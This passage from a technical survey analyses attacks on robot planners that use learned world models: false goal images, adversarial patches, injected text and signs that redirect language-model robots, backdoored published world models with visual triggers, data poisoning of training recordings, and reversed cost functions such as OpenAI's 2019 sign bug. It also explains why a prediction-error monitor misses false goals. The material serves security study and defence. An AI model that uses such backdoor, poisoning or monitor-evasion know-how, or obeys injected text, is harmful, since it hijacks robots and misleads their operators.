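| Reacher | 61.2% | 60.4% | 29.6% | 26.0% | 17.6% |
| Cube | 70.0% | 70.8% | 53.6% | 53.2% | 55.6% |

Success on Cube fell by only 17 points at 8/255, even though the attack fooled the encoder as well as it did on Push-T. In 183 of the 250 episodes, the cube was already within 4 centimetres of the goal at the start, so the arm could succeed by leaving it alone. In the other 67, the planner succeeded only 38.8% of the time even without an attack, so there were few successes for the attack to prevent.

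The attack caused 42 extra failures on Cube, 35 of them in episodes where the cube started at the goal. In those cases, the false goal apparently led the arm to disturb a cube it should have left in place. The planner still succeeded in 62.3% of the episodes where the cube started at the goal, down from 81.4%. A planner that struggles to move cubes will also struggle to move one to a false goal, so a more capable planner might be easier to misdirect on this task.

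In the Reacher experiments, the rendering software drew the checkered floor slightly out of line with the floor in the training images. This misalignment moved the embedding further than a real arm movement of 23 degrees did. Success fell from 56.0% to 27.3% when one of these pictures was the goal, even though it showed the arm in the correct pose. Bhosikar and colleagues therefore used real images as the false goals for Reacher, so that they wouldn't attribute failures caused by the floor to the attack.

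Strong random noise can also make the planner fail. In *Flow-JEPA*, Huo, Song and Luo (2026) added noise to a small area of the background, well away from the block and the pusher. The noise had a standard deviation of 100 at its centre, while Bhosikar and colleagues' noise went up to 8 on the same scale. LeWorldModel's success on Push-T fell from 96% to 58%, and a larger noisy area reduced it almost to chance. An attacker might therefore be able to disrupt the planner without knowing its weights, but this noise is easy to see and doesn't let the attacker choose where the block goes.

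### Why the monitor misses a false goal

LeWorldModel has one check that runs during a task. At each step, it compares the embedding that the world model predicted with the embedding of the image that arrives. A large difference, which Maes and colleagues call "surprise", suggests that something physically implausible has happened.

The monitor flagged every clip with a single false camera image, because the block seemed to jump 17 pixels and back, which raised surprise by a factor of at least 23. It did much worse when the attacker shifted the block by the same amount in every image, since the block then appeared to move normally, but in the wrong place. With the threshold set so that 5% of clean clips raised a false alarm, the monitor caught between 42% and 59% of these attacks.

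A monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what the camera shows can't detect a false goal picture, because the model never predicts the goal. Testing the model doesn't help either, because its weights are the official ones. Bhosikar and colleagues suggest checking whether the goal picture is consistent with the first camera image, but they didn't test this or any other new defence.

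### What the attacker needs

The attack on LeWorldModel is white-box, meaning it relies on the encoder's weights. Bhosikar and colleagues didn't test whether an altered picture made for one encoder would fool another. They also edited digital files, not objects in front of a camera. Changes of four brightness levels would probably not survive printing, lighting and camera noise, so the most plausible target is a goal picture stored or sent as a file.

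The attacker also needs a picture of the false scene. The experimenters mostly produced it by changing the simulator's state, which an outsider can't do. Bhosikar and colleagues expect that an outsider could estimate the scene from the images instead, and their position-reading network makes that plausible.

These attacks may not be limited to small models. In *BadWorld*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2026) made faint changes to the starting image of world models that generate video, which severely degraded the predicted video whatever actions the user chose. They measured video quality and didn't connect the models to a planner, so the effect on a robot's choices is unknown.

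### A patch that spoils the best plans

An attacker who can't edit whole images might still be able to put something in view of the camera. In *TRAP*, Duan, Zhang and Luo (2026) designed a visible patch that makes an agent's best plans look worse than they are. The patch works on any image, so the attacker needs to compute it only once.

The patch works because a planner acts on the ranking of its plans. Adding 5 to the cost of each of the delivery robot's routes raises the costs from 10, 9 and 11 to 15, 14 and 16, but the robot still takes the detour. If only the detour's cost rises, from 9 to 11, the robot takes the direct route, even though the average cost has risen by less than 1. An attack that makes the predictions as wrong as possible can therefore be less effective than one that slightly raises the predicted costs of the few plans the planner might choose.

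Duan and colleagues' attacker first records a few episodes of the agent's normal behaviour. For each recorded image, the world model then imagines futures with and without the patch and scores them. These are rewards, so higher is better. With J as the score, the effect of the patch is

ΔJ = J(with patch) − J(without patch)

The attacker adjusts the patch to make ΔJ negative where the clean scores are highest. Two penalties stabilize the search. One applies when the patch raises a score, and the other when it lowers a score more than necessary. In a test with a fainter patch, the full method cut the agent's reward by 41.4%. The cut was 31.3% without the two penalties, and the attack had almost no effect without the focus on high scores.

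Duan and colleagues describe this as an attack on the ranking of plans, but their formula selects the highest-scoring steps within each imagined future and never compares one future with another. A separate measurement supports their explanation better, because many imagined futures changed rank when the patch was present.

The patch was tested on two agents, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, in simulated tasks and video games. The table shows the average loss of reward for some of the tasks.

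| Agent | Task | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Hopper | 51.2% | 99.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | Cheetah | 9.3% | 98.4% |
| TD-MPC2 | Walker | 1.9% | 92.4% |
| DreamerV3 | Crafter | −0.1% | 63.2% |
| DreamerV3 | Humanoid | 3.1% | 69.8% |
| DreamerV3 | Cheetah | −0.4% | 22.8% |
| DreamerV3 | Walker | −0.2% | 18.5% |
| DreamerV3 | Breakout | 97.1% | 98.8% |

The TD-MPC2 results are the most relevant to planners. Huo and colleagues note that DreamerV3 acts through a trained policy instead of searching. The patch therefore has no ranking of plans to disrupt at run time. On the two tasks that both agents attempted, TD-MPC2 lost far more of its reward than DreamerV3 did. Planning at run time may make an agent more vulnerable to the patch, but two tasks aren't enough to establish this because the agents differ in many other ways.

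The Atari games, such as Breakout, provide almost no evidence for the method, because a random patch already ruins DreamerV3's score. Duan and colleagues also report an "attack success rate", the share of episodes with a lower reward than their clean counterparts. On several tasks where a random patch has no average effect, its success rate is still between 44% and 50%, about what chance would produce, so the loss of reward is a better measure.

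Duan and colleagues call the patch a backdoor and its appearance in the image a trigger. But TRAP doesn't change the model's weights, unlike the backdoor in the tampered version of LeWorldModel. Getting the model from a trustworthy source therefore protects a buyer against a planted backdoor but not against TRAP.

The attacker needs to read the model's weights, and the experimenters added the patch digitally to simulated images. The patch only makes the agent perform badly, while the false goal picture can steer it to an outcome the attacker chooses. Common image filters weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

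### When the cost comes from text

Goal pictures are inconvenient, since someone has to photograph the finished task before the robot starts. Several recent planners use written instructions instead. In Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded World Model*, the goal embedding comes from the instruction, and the cost is

C = −cos(predicted future, instruction)

The predicted future and the text instruction are both embeddings from a model trained to match videos with descriptions. The cosine between them is 1 when they point in the same direction, so the best plan is the one whose predicted future best fits the text. A real robot arm completed 55 of 60 pick-and-place tasks this way. Whoever controls the instruction controls the cost, much as with a goal picture. The current camera image also affects the instruction's embedding, so a false image could distort both the prediction and the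 goal.

*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) translates an instruction into a target in the world model's embedding space and can predict a new target at every planning step. An attacker would therefore have repeated chances to interfere, whereas LeWorldModel encodes its goal once.

Other systems have a language model write the cost function itself. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), a language model chooses the parameters of a reward, and a conventional planner finds movements that maximise it. *VoxPoser* (2023) uses code written by a language model to build two three-dimensional maps, one of places the robot's hand should go and one of places it should avoid. The planner's cost combines them with weights of 2 and 1 respectively.

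Cicek, Er and Oguz (2026), in *CoRAL*, give the language model more freedom. It can use any terms that the robot can calculate from positions, states and actions. Their example of a cost for pushing an object is

C = Σ [ w_d ‖p_target − p_object‖² + w_c × (1 if there is no contact, otherwise 0) + w_u ‖u‖² ]

The sum runs over the steps of the plan. The first term penalises distance between the object and its target, the second penalises losing contact with the object, and the third penalises large movements u. The language model picks the terms and the three weights. The planner runs ten times a second, and if it keeps failing, the language model can rewrite the cost during the task.

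In such a system, an attacker might be able to reverse the cost function through text alone, without access to the planner's code. If a misleading sentence led the language model to give w_c a negative value, the planner would treat losing contact as an advantage, which would be a true cost reversal. The effect could also last, because CoRAL saves cost functions from successful attempts and reuses them on similar tasks. If an attempt with a corrupted cost function still counted as a success, CoRAL could reuse that function after the misleading text was gone.

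The closest experiment is in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024), which attacked VoxPoser. The attacker poisoned the worked examples that show the language model how to write its code. When a trigger word appeared in an instruction, the model wrote code that produced a false map, and the robot reached for the wrong object. The attack succeeded 83.3% of the time and activated without the trigger 6.7% of the time. An attacker can therefore corrupt a cost function through the text given to a language model, but this attack required access to the system's examples, not just to its instructions or surroundings.

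More recent experiments have used the easier route, but on robots without a written cost function. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) studied several robots that used a language model to plan their actions directly. They injected commands into the robots' instructions and into what the robots perceived. The injected text caused harmful actions and could spread from one robot to others through shared prompts.

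Text in the physical world can also redirect a robot. *CHAI* (2025) used specially designed signs against drones and vehicles controlled by models that interpret images and text. In one scenario, a sign marks a crowded rooftop as the safe place for a drone to land. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) put a printed label on an object in a simulated home, so that the robot recorded the wrong object on its map. The robot kept using that record even when the label was out of sight. This attack altered the goal through an input, so the robot headed for the wrong object even though the planner's rule for choosing a path was unchanged.

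No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have injected text into a planner like CoRAL and checked how the cost changed. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that use large pretrained models, and their categories of attack don't include written cost functions. They left world models out of their main analysis because little security research covers them, and discussed them as an open research direction. The experiments on language-model robots and on VoxPoser make such an attack plausible, but they don't show how often a language model would turn misleading text into a harmful cost, or whether the planner could then find a way to act on it.

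## Changing the learned model so that the wrong plan looks cheapest

A planner with the right cost function, the right goal and accurate camera images can still choose the wrong plan if its world model makes false predictions. Suppose the delivery robot's model predicts a risk of 2.4 on the direct route, when the true risk is 3. The robot then calculates the route's cost as

4 + 2 × 2.4 = 8.8

This is less than the detour's 9, so the robot takes the direct route. An engineer who checked the cost function would find time + 2 × risk, as intended.

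Any predicted risk below 2.5 on the direct route would have the same effect. So would a predicted risk above 1.5 on the detour, where the true value is 1.

As with TRAP's patch, the error has to change the plans' ranking. If the model underestimated every risk by 20%, the direct route would still appear to cost 8.8, but the detour would appear to cost 7 + 2 × 0.8 = 8.6, so the robot would take the detour. This harmless model would score worse on a test of average prediction error than the one that is wrong only about the direct route.

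Wang and colleagues note that the planner's search determines which parts of a world model matter most. Planners also run into harmful errors that nobody planted, but an attacker can put errors in exactly the parts of the model that the search will use.

### A backdoor in a published world model

As world models become more expensive to train, more people will probably download one instead of training their own. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who publishes a tampered copy of LeWorldModel. After the release, the attacker has no access to the victim's system. The victim runs the standard planner with their own goal pictures, and any further training uses clean data.

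In the main experiments, the trigger is a small red square in the camera image. When the square appears, the attacker wants the planner to choose a particular action, such as turning both joints of an arm in a certain direction. Otherwise, the robot should work normally.

A backdoor in an image classifier can pair a trigger with a label, but a world model outputs only predictions, not labels or actions. The attacker can train the encoder to give every image with a red square nearly the same embedding, whatever else is in the scene. This fixes the starting point for the model's predictions but doesn't determine which plan CEM will choose. Duan and colleagues argue that a distortion in a single prediction often fades or cancels out over a multi-step plan before it can change the ranking of plans.

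The attacker therefore also has to change what the model predicts from that starting point, so that plans built on the target action appear to end closest to the goal. These plans need to form a low-cost region that is wide enough for the first round to find and that keeps attracting the search in later rounds. CEM would be unlikely to sample a single low-cost plan with high-cost neighbours, and one plan would have little effect on the mean of the 30 plans that survive each round. The attacker doesn't know the victim's goal either, so the false predictions have to favour the target action for many possible goals.

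CEM's sharp cut-off between the best 30 plans and the rest makes the attack hard to train, because standard training methods need the result to change smoothly with the model's weights. Riaño and colleagues replaced the cut-off with a smooth approximation, in which lower-cost plans count for more, and trained the world model until this approximate planner settled on the target action. When they used a simpler approximation that picked only the lowest-cost plan in a single round, the attack captured only about one step of each plan on the real planner.

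### How well the backdoor works

Riaño and colleagues tested the attack on LeWorldModel's four standard tasks. They measured alignment, the cosine between the planner's action and the attacker's target while the trigger is visible, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Task | Original model, no trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
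| Reacher | 81.0% | 78.0% | 10.7% | 0.95 |
| Two-Room | 88.0% | 86.7% | 28.7% | 0.89 |
| Push-T | 90.0% | 82.0% | 1.3% | 0.88 |
| Cube | 72.0% | 66.7% | 24.7% | 0.69 |

The backdoor reduced success on Push-T by 8 points even without the trigger. On the other tasks, the differences were within the normal variation between training runs. The robot still completed about a quarter of triggered episodes on Two-Room and Cube, where the target action sometimes leads to the goal.

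Part of the damage on Reacher comes from the red square itself. Showing the same square to clean models cut their success from 81% to 52% on Reacher and by at most 8 points on the other tasks. But the clean models' actions had an alignment of about zero on every task, so the square alone doesn't explain why the backdoored planner moves in the attacker's direction.

The attacker needs to shape the cost surface to control what the robot does, but not to make it fail. Without that part of the training, alignment on Reacher fell from 0.95 to 0.14, and the share of hijacked steps (triggered steps with an alignment above 0.8) fell from 95% to zero. The robot still succeeded in only 4% of triggered episodes.

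Changing the planner's settings gave the victim little protection. In tests with 128 to 512 candidates, 10 to 60 survivors and 5 to 50 rounds, the attack still hijacked at least 81% of triggered steps on Reacher.

Unlike an attacker who falsifies the goal picture, this one chooses a movement rather than an outcome. Pushing an arm to the left might knock over a cup or do nothing, depending on where the arm is when the trigger appears. The experiments were all run in simulation and didn't test whether a printed red square in front of a real camera would work.

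### Trained policies and physical triggers

Some victims will train a policy in the world model, as in Dreamer, instead of planning with it. For this case, Riaño and colleagues changed the model so that, from the triggered starting point, the target action keeps the imagined future stable and every other action leads to a dead end with a low value. A policy trained in this model learns to choose the target action from that starting point, even though it never sees the trigger during training.

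A simulated walker trained this way scored 961 without the trigger and 42 with it, while one trained in a clean model scored 958. The backdoor also worked when the victim trained the walker to run, a task the attacker hadn't prepared for. The trigger cut the walker's score from 445 to 40, although only four of its six joints moved as the attacker intended.

*TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a coloured sphere in the simulated scene as the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to edit camera images. Its attack on planners changes only the world model, training it to score the target action above its strongest competitors by a fixed margin.

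On TD-MPC2, the sphere was visible for 16% of each episode. During that time, the planner's actions moved closer to the target, but average task performance fell by only 6% to 45%, depending on the set of tasks. TD-MPC2 plans from a short run of recent images, so it recovers soon after the sphere disappears. On one task, keeping the sphere visible for the whole episode increased the drop in performance from 18% to nearly 100%.

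Agents with a longer memory often kept taking the target action after the sphere disappeared, mainly because the model had been trained to make them do so. When Huang and colleagues left out that part of the training, the agent's actions on one DreamerV3 task returned most of the way to normal once the sphere was gone. In Riaño and colleagues' experiments, both the planner and the walker returned to normal behaviour when the trigger disappeared.

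TrojanWorld doesn't corrupt a separate safety cost, so it isn't the missing test of Liu and colleagues' warning.

### Repairing a backdoored model

A victim who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it by training the model further on clean data. Riaño and colleagues tested this on Reacher, along with methods that delete parts of the network or train it to imitate a partly repaired copy.

| Repair | Success, no trigger | Success, trigger | Hijacked steps |
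|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 10.6% | 95.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81% | 8% | 39.2% |
| Delete the least active 10% of units, then fine-tune | 82% | 7% | 38.7% |
| Delete the most sensitive 20% of units | 77% | 5% | 61.5% |
| Delete the most sensitive 80% of units | 32% | 16% | 23.1% |
| Imitate a fine-tuned copy | 67% | 5% | 27.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning cut the share of hijacked steps from 95% to 39%, but the robot still failed almost every time the trigger appeared. When the trigger was present, the robot succeeded less than 10% of the time after every repair in the table except one, and that repair also ruined its normal performance.

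Even a perfect repair might not bring triggered success back to 81%, because the red square lowers a clean, fine-tuned model's success rate to 52%. The repaired model succeeds 8% of the time, 44 points below that, so most of the remaining failure comes from the backdoor. The backdoor no longer reliably controls the robot's movements, but it still stops the robot from finishing the task.

Riaño and colleagues attribute this to the absence of the trigger from the clean data. Fine-tuning corrects predictions about the scenes in the data, so the false predictions that follow the trigger get little or no correction.

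Stronger fine-tuning can remove the backdoor, but it can also make the model much worse. After moderate fine-tuning, the walker scored 952 without the trigger and 17 with it. With training updates 30 times larger, it scored 648 without the trigger and 670 with it, so the trigger no longer lowered the score. But the same treatment reduced a clean model's score from about 957 to 156. A victim with enough data to repair that damage might do better to train a new model.

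The repairs that Huang and colleagues tried on one DreamerV3 task were no more successful. The best one, deleting units and then retraining the model, reduced the performance loss under the trigger from 50% to 28%, but the agent still followed the target action closely while the sphere was visible. Methods for detecting backdoored models were also incomplete.

### Poisoning the data for later training

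Developers may also update a clean world model with recordings from robots in use. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes SWAAP, an attack on those recordings. The attacker changes only the recorded outcomes of the robot's actions, whereas Ma and colleagues' attacker changes only the rewards.

SWAAP first looks for a world model that is close to the truth but makes the planner fail. This is an optimisation problem with two levels. Written for costs, it is

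choose m to maximise C(π_m) − λD(m)

where π_m is the plan or policy π that minimises C_m(π)

Here m is a candidate world model, C_m(π) is the cost it predicts for π, and C is the true cost. D(m) measures how far the model's predictions are from the truth, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to keeping D(m) small. At the inner level, the victim plans as well as possible with the false model. At the outer level, the attacker searches for a model that makes this planning lead to bad results.

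Suppose we measure an attack by the total change it makes to the delivery robot's predicted risks. The attacker can make the robot take the direct route, which has a true cost of 10, by changing one prediction by just over 0.5. Making it take the long way, which has a true cost of 11, requires a total change of just over 1.5. The direct route's predicted risk has to rise by just over 0.5 and the detour's by just over 1, so that both appear to cost more than 11.

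| Route the attacker wants | True cost | Change needed | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour (no attack) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Direct | 10 | 0.5 | 10 − 0.5λ |
| Long way | 11 | 1.5 | 11 − 1.5λ |

If λ is below 1, the attacker does best by sending the robot the long way. If λ is between 1 and 2, the attacker does best by sending it along the direct route, and above 2, by leaving the model unchanged.

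A neural network has too many possible settings to compare in a table, so Hu and colleagues alternate between improving the victim's policy in the current model and adjusting the model. They derive a formula for how the total reward depends on the model's predictions. The formula weights each predicted step by its reward and the value of the state it leads to, so the attacker can tell which predictions to change.

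The attacker can't install the harmful model, so in the second stage of SWAAP they try to make the victim's own training produce it. They make small edits to some of the recorded outcomes so that fine-tuning moves the victim model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the harmful model's predictions would.

### How much SWAAP reduces performance

In the main experiments, the victim was a TD-MPC2 agent whose world model was trained on a million clean steps and then fine-tuned on 5,000 more, of which the attacker could edit 10%. Hu and colleagues compared SWAAP with random edits and with installing the harmful model directly, which a data poisoner can't do. The table shows the agent's average reward on six of the 12 tasks. Lower numbers mean a more damaging attack.

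| Task | No attack | Random edits | SWAAP | Harmful model installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog run | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Humanoid walk | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Cheetah run | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
| Soccer | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 1,555 |
| Push | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |
| Stack cube | 170 | 137 | 141 | 106 |

SWAAP reduced the reward by 4% to 25% across all 12 tasks, with a median of about 11%. Random edits did more damage than SWAAP on Push and slightly more on Stack cube, so searching for a harmful model didn't help the attacker on those tasks. On Humanoid walk, the harmful model cut the reward by almost two-thirds when installed directly. Poisoning achieved only a small part of that reduction, so finding a harmful model is evidently easier than getting the victim's training to produce it.

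The damage grows with the share of data poisoned and the size of the edits. In a separate test on Humanoid walk, with looser limits on the edits, the reward fell from 866 to 844 with 1% of the data poisoned, 739 with 5%, 521 with 10% and 242 with 30%. Results varied widely between episodes. When the attacker edited the same 500 steps but the victim fine-tuned on 25,000 steps instead of 5,000, the reward was 679 instead of 521.

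The attack did much more damage when the agent planned further ahead. SWAAP reduced the reward on Humanoid walk from 855 to 594 with a planning horizon of three steps, and from 687 to 49 with six. A longer plan gives small errors more steps in which to grow. These figures come from only 10 episodes per setting, but a similar pattern appeared when the planner considered 256 or 1,024 candidate plans instead of 512.

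Hu and colleagues also attacked DINO-WM, which, like LeWorldModel, uses CEM to plan towards a goal image. With 15% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, success on Push-T fell from 92% to 77%. Directly installing the harmful model reduced it to 72%, so in this case poisoning did most of the damage that direct installation did.

The attacker in these tests knew the victim's weights. In a preliminary test where the attacker didn't know them, it prepared the data using a different model, trained only on the soccer task. The victim's reward on that task fell from 1,380 to 1,115, but the standard deviations were 382 and 442, so this is weak evidence that the attack transfers.

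*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) studies controllers that plan directly from recorded data. It proves that if an attacker can change the unprotected part of the recordings arbitrarily, nobody can detect the poisoning from the dataset alone. Unprotected recordings are then useless for designing a controller with worst-case guarantees. This attacker is more powerful than SWAAP's, which makes limited edits to a limited share of the data.

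### What each attacker needs and gets

*Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) distinguishes supply-chain attackers, who work through upstream providers, from insiders, who can reach the training pipeline or stored data. The backdoor attacks mostly fit the first description and SWAAP the second, although a compromised logging service could give an outsider access to the recordings.

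| | Backdoored world model | SWAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Trains and publishes the model, then makes the trigger appear | Edits recorded outcomes, and in the main tests knows the model's weights |
| Target | A chosen action | Lower reward, with no particular behaviour in mind |
| When it acts | While the trigger is visible, or for longer in some agents with memory | Whenever the planner relies on the corrupted predictions |
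| Further clean training | Moderate fine-tuning weakens control but doesn't restore the task | No direct test, but more clean data in the same training run reduces the damage |

SWAAP needs no trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to be near the robot when it fails. But the attacker also can't choose when it fails, and a robot that performs worse all the time is more likely to attract attention than one that fails only when a red square is in view.

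SWAAP may also be easier to undo than a backdoor. The false predictions it causes concern ordinary scenes, which the robot will record again as it works, so later updates with clean data should gradually correct them. A backdoor could survive many such updates because its trigger might never appear in the data.

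## What a planner does with a reversed or slightly wrong cost

If someone flips the sign of the delivery robot's whole cost function, the robot looks for the route with the highest original cost. That is the long route, which is slow but carries no risk. Flipping a single term gives different results.

| Cost the robot minimises | Direct | Detour | Long way | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| time + 2 × risk (correct) | 10 | 9 | 11 | Detour |
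| −time − 2 × risk (all reversed) | −10 | −9 | −11 | Long way |
| time − 2 × risk (risk reversed) | −2 | 5 | 11 | Direct |
| −time + 2 × risk (time reversed) | 2 | −5 | −11 | Long way |

Reversing only the risk term is the most dangerous of these changes. The time term still favours short trips, so the robot makes its delivery in 4 minutes instead of 7, but by the riskiest route. An agent with a wholly reversed cost usually fails at its task, so its operator will probably notice. With one term reversed, the agent can still do its task well while seeking out what that term was meant to prevent.

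This isn't a strict rule, because the outcome depends on the available plans. Suppose a fourth route had a time of 10 and a risk of 5. Its correct cost would be 20, the highest of the four, so the robot with the wholly reversed cost would take it. The robot with only the risk term reversed would still take the direct route, because that route's cost of −2 is lower than the fourth route's 10 − 10 = 0.

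### Costs with no upper limit

The delivery robot has only a few routes to choose from. If it could plan any route, the fully reversed cost would have no minimum, because driving for another hour would always lower it. The planner would then choose a route at the limit of what it can represent, such as the longest trip that fits within its planning horizon.

LeWorldModel's cost has the same property. The squared distance to the goal embedding can't go below zero, but it has no upper limit. Reversing it gives

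C = −‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

so the planner looks for actions whose predicted outcome is as far from the goal embedding as possible. Extreme actions are the likeliest to produce extreme predictions, but they are rare in the recordings that the model learned from, so those predictions may be worthless. The robot might knock the block off the table, or it might wave its arm about to no effect.

The shape of the embedding space makes this worse. Bhosikar and colleagues found that the embedding distance between two Push-T scenes levels off once the block has moved about 32 pixels. Most real scenes with the block far from the goal therefore have about the same reversed cost, so errors in the model's predictions could easily determine which one the planner aims for. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that reverses this cost.

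A reversed term is more dangerous when it has a limited range and the model predicts it well. If risk scores run from 0 to 10 and the robot has recorded plenty of risky trips, its planner can find a route that really is dangerous.

### A sign error at OpenAI

The best-known accidental reversal happened at OpenAI in 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers trained a language model to continue book passages in a positive and happy way. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) identifies the model as a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. People compared continuations, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the language model was trained to get high rewards.

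The training score had two parts:

score = r − β × KL

Here r is the reward, and KL measures how far the trained model has moved from the original one. The penalty keeps the text natural, and β sets its weight. Under this score, the ideal model produces text y with a probability proportional to

ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where ρ(y) is the probability that the original model gives to y. With β = 0.5, a continuation with a reward of 1 is about 55 times as likely as an equally natural one with a reward of −1.

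Then a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that a reversed reward alone tends to make a model write nonsense, but this bug also reversed the KL penalty. The two changes apparently cancelled out for the penalty, so the model still trained towards natural language, but with the lowest rewards. In the formula, r(y) became −r(y) and ρ(y) did not change, so the continuation with a reward of −1 was now the one that was 55 times as likely.

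The labellers' instructions told them to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model quickly learned to write only such text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

This was a partial reversal, and the penalty, which kept its proper direction, made the result worse. Without it, the model would probably have drifted into nonsense. Something similar could happen to a planner that penalises plans unlike its training data. The penalty is a sensible precaution against model errors, but it would also keep a planner with a reversed goal to plans whose outcomes it can predict well.

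The OpenAI model was a trained policy. Unlike a planner, it didn't search over predicted futures when it wrote, and the reversed score affected it only through training. The case is good evidence that a sign error can get into real code and produce competent bad behaviour, but it doesn't show how a robot with a world model would behave.

A deliberate reversal in drug design comes closer to planning because it involved a search. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, describes a group that inverted the scoring of a drug-design system so that it rewarded predicted toxicity. In under six hours, the system generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical warfare agents. The group published the result as a warning. The experiment shows how easily someone can redirect such a search, but the group never made any of the molecules, so the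 toxicity of the new candidates is only a prediction.

### Keeping a goal away from its opposite

Computers usually store a number's sign in a single bit, so a very small fault can turn a goal into its opposite. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that designers of powerful AI systems should make it impossible for such a fault to cause outcomes worse than human extinction. If an agent maximises V, a complete description of what people value, reversing the sign would make it maximise −V. The forum question *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* cites OpenAI's accident as a reason to take this risk seriously.

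One possible patch is to add a decoy term W to the agent's goal, which makes the worst possible event something harmless, such as the existence of a piece of paper with a certain string of characters on it. If the sign of the goal flips, the agent fills the universe with such pieces of paper instead of causing what people dread most.

The delivery robot could also have a decoy, such as parking in an empty corner of the depot, which takes 3 minutes and carries no risk. Suppose its cost function adds 100 points for parking there. Parking then has a cost of 103, so the robot normally never does it. If the whole cost flips, parking has a cost of −103, below the long way's −11, and the robot parks. But if only the risk term flips, parking still has a cost of 103, and the robot takes the direct route at −2. The decoy therefore protects against a reversal of the whole cost but not against a reversal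 of the risk term alone, which is the term that matters most.

Yudkowsky rejects the decoy for a different reason. A sufficiently capable agent would realise that the harmless event is likely only because its own goal mentions it, so it would have a reason to leave W out of any successor it builds. A delivery robot that can't redesign itself doesn't have this problem.

He would prefer that an early powerful system not represent complete human values at all, and especially not the outcomes people consider worse than death. Such a system would carry out limited tasks and avoid every side effect its operators hadn't approved. If people trained it with labelled examples, they would give death and anything worse the same label, "bad". Flipping the sign then couldn't direct the system to the worst outcomes, because nothing in it would distinguish them from other bad ones.

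But an agent also needs this information to avoid the worst outcomes. One reader commenting on Arbital's copy of the article points out that without it, an agent choosing between a terrible outcome and a far worse one wouldn't care which it got. Another argues that values are comparative, so a system can hardly learn what people want without learning what they don't want.

Ordinary planners face a milder version of the same trade-off. LeWorldModel's cost has no term for danger, so reversing it can't make danger a goal, but the correct cost does nothing to prevent danger either. The delivery robot's cost penalizes risk, so a misplaced minus sign makes the robot seek it.

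### Why search favours underestimated costs

Most errors in a cost are much smaller than a reversal, but a planner's search can magnify them. Suppose N plans all have the same true cost, and the world model's prediction for each plan has its own random error, independent of the others. Let p be the chance that the model underestimates a given plan's cost by at least t. The chance that it makes no such error on any of the N plans is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one plan looks too cheap by t or more is

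1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance of underestimating a plan's cost by at least 2 is 2.3%. The chance that this happens at least once is 7% with 3 plans, 50% with 30, and 99.9% with 300. Because the planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, its prediction for that plan will almost certainly be too low, even though the model is right on average.

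Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. In their simplest example, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse*, someone chooses among three equally good options using estimates with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the chosen option is 0.85 worse than its estimate. For N options with bell-shaped errors of standard deviation σ, the average shortfall is at most σ√(2 ln N), so it grows only slowly with N.

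When all the plans are equally good, the curse leads only to disappointment. It does harm when many plans are bad and few are good. Suppose one good plan has a true cost of 0, every other plan has a true cost of 3, and the errors still have a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of bad plans | Average underestimate for the cheapest-looking bad plan | How often a bad plan looks cheapest overall |
|---|---|---|
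| 10 | 1.5 | 10% |
| 300 | 2.9 | 45% |
| 9,000 | 3.8 | 79% |

The world model is equally accurate in every row. The planner makes worse choices only because it considers more bad plans, and an error could make any one of them look best. A larger gap between the good plan and the rest would help. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, confirm that the average disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

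The assumption of independent errors matters a great deal. Any error that all the plans share leaves their ranking unchanged, so only the part that differs between plans affects the choice. Let ρ now stand for the correlation between any two plans' errors. The part that differs has a standard deviation of

σ√(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.75, this is half of σ. In the example with 9,000 bad plans, a bad plan would then have the lowest estimated cost about 2% of the time, instead of 79%.

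In a real planner, however, neighbouring plans probably share much more of their error than distant ones do. Pushing the block slightly left or slightly further left gives the world model similar inputs, so its predictions tend to be wrong in similar ways. 9,000 candidates therefore provide far fewer than 9,000 independent chances of a large error, but the errors also come in patches of similar plans, which CEM is good at finding.

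A single plan with an underestimated cost has little influence on CEM, but a region of similar underestimated plans can fill the set it keeps, and the next round then samples more plans from that region. An attacker tampering with the world model has to create such a region deliberately, but ordinary training can leave some by accident.

### What longer searches find

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) looked for this effect in two released world models, LeWorldModel and DINO-WM. It tested them on Cube and on two tasks in which an agent has to get through a door into another room. Each planner used the standard search, with 30 rounds of 300 candidates, on 148 to 200 problems per task.

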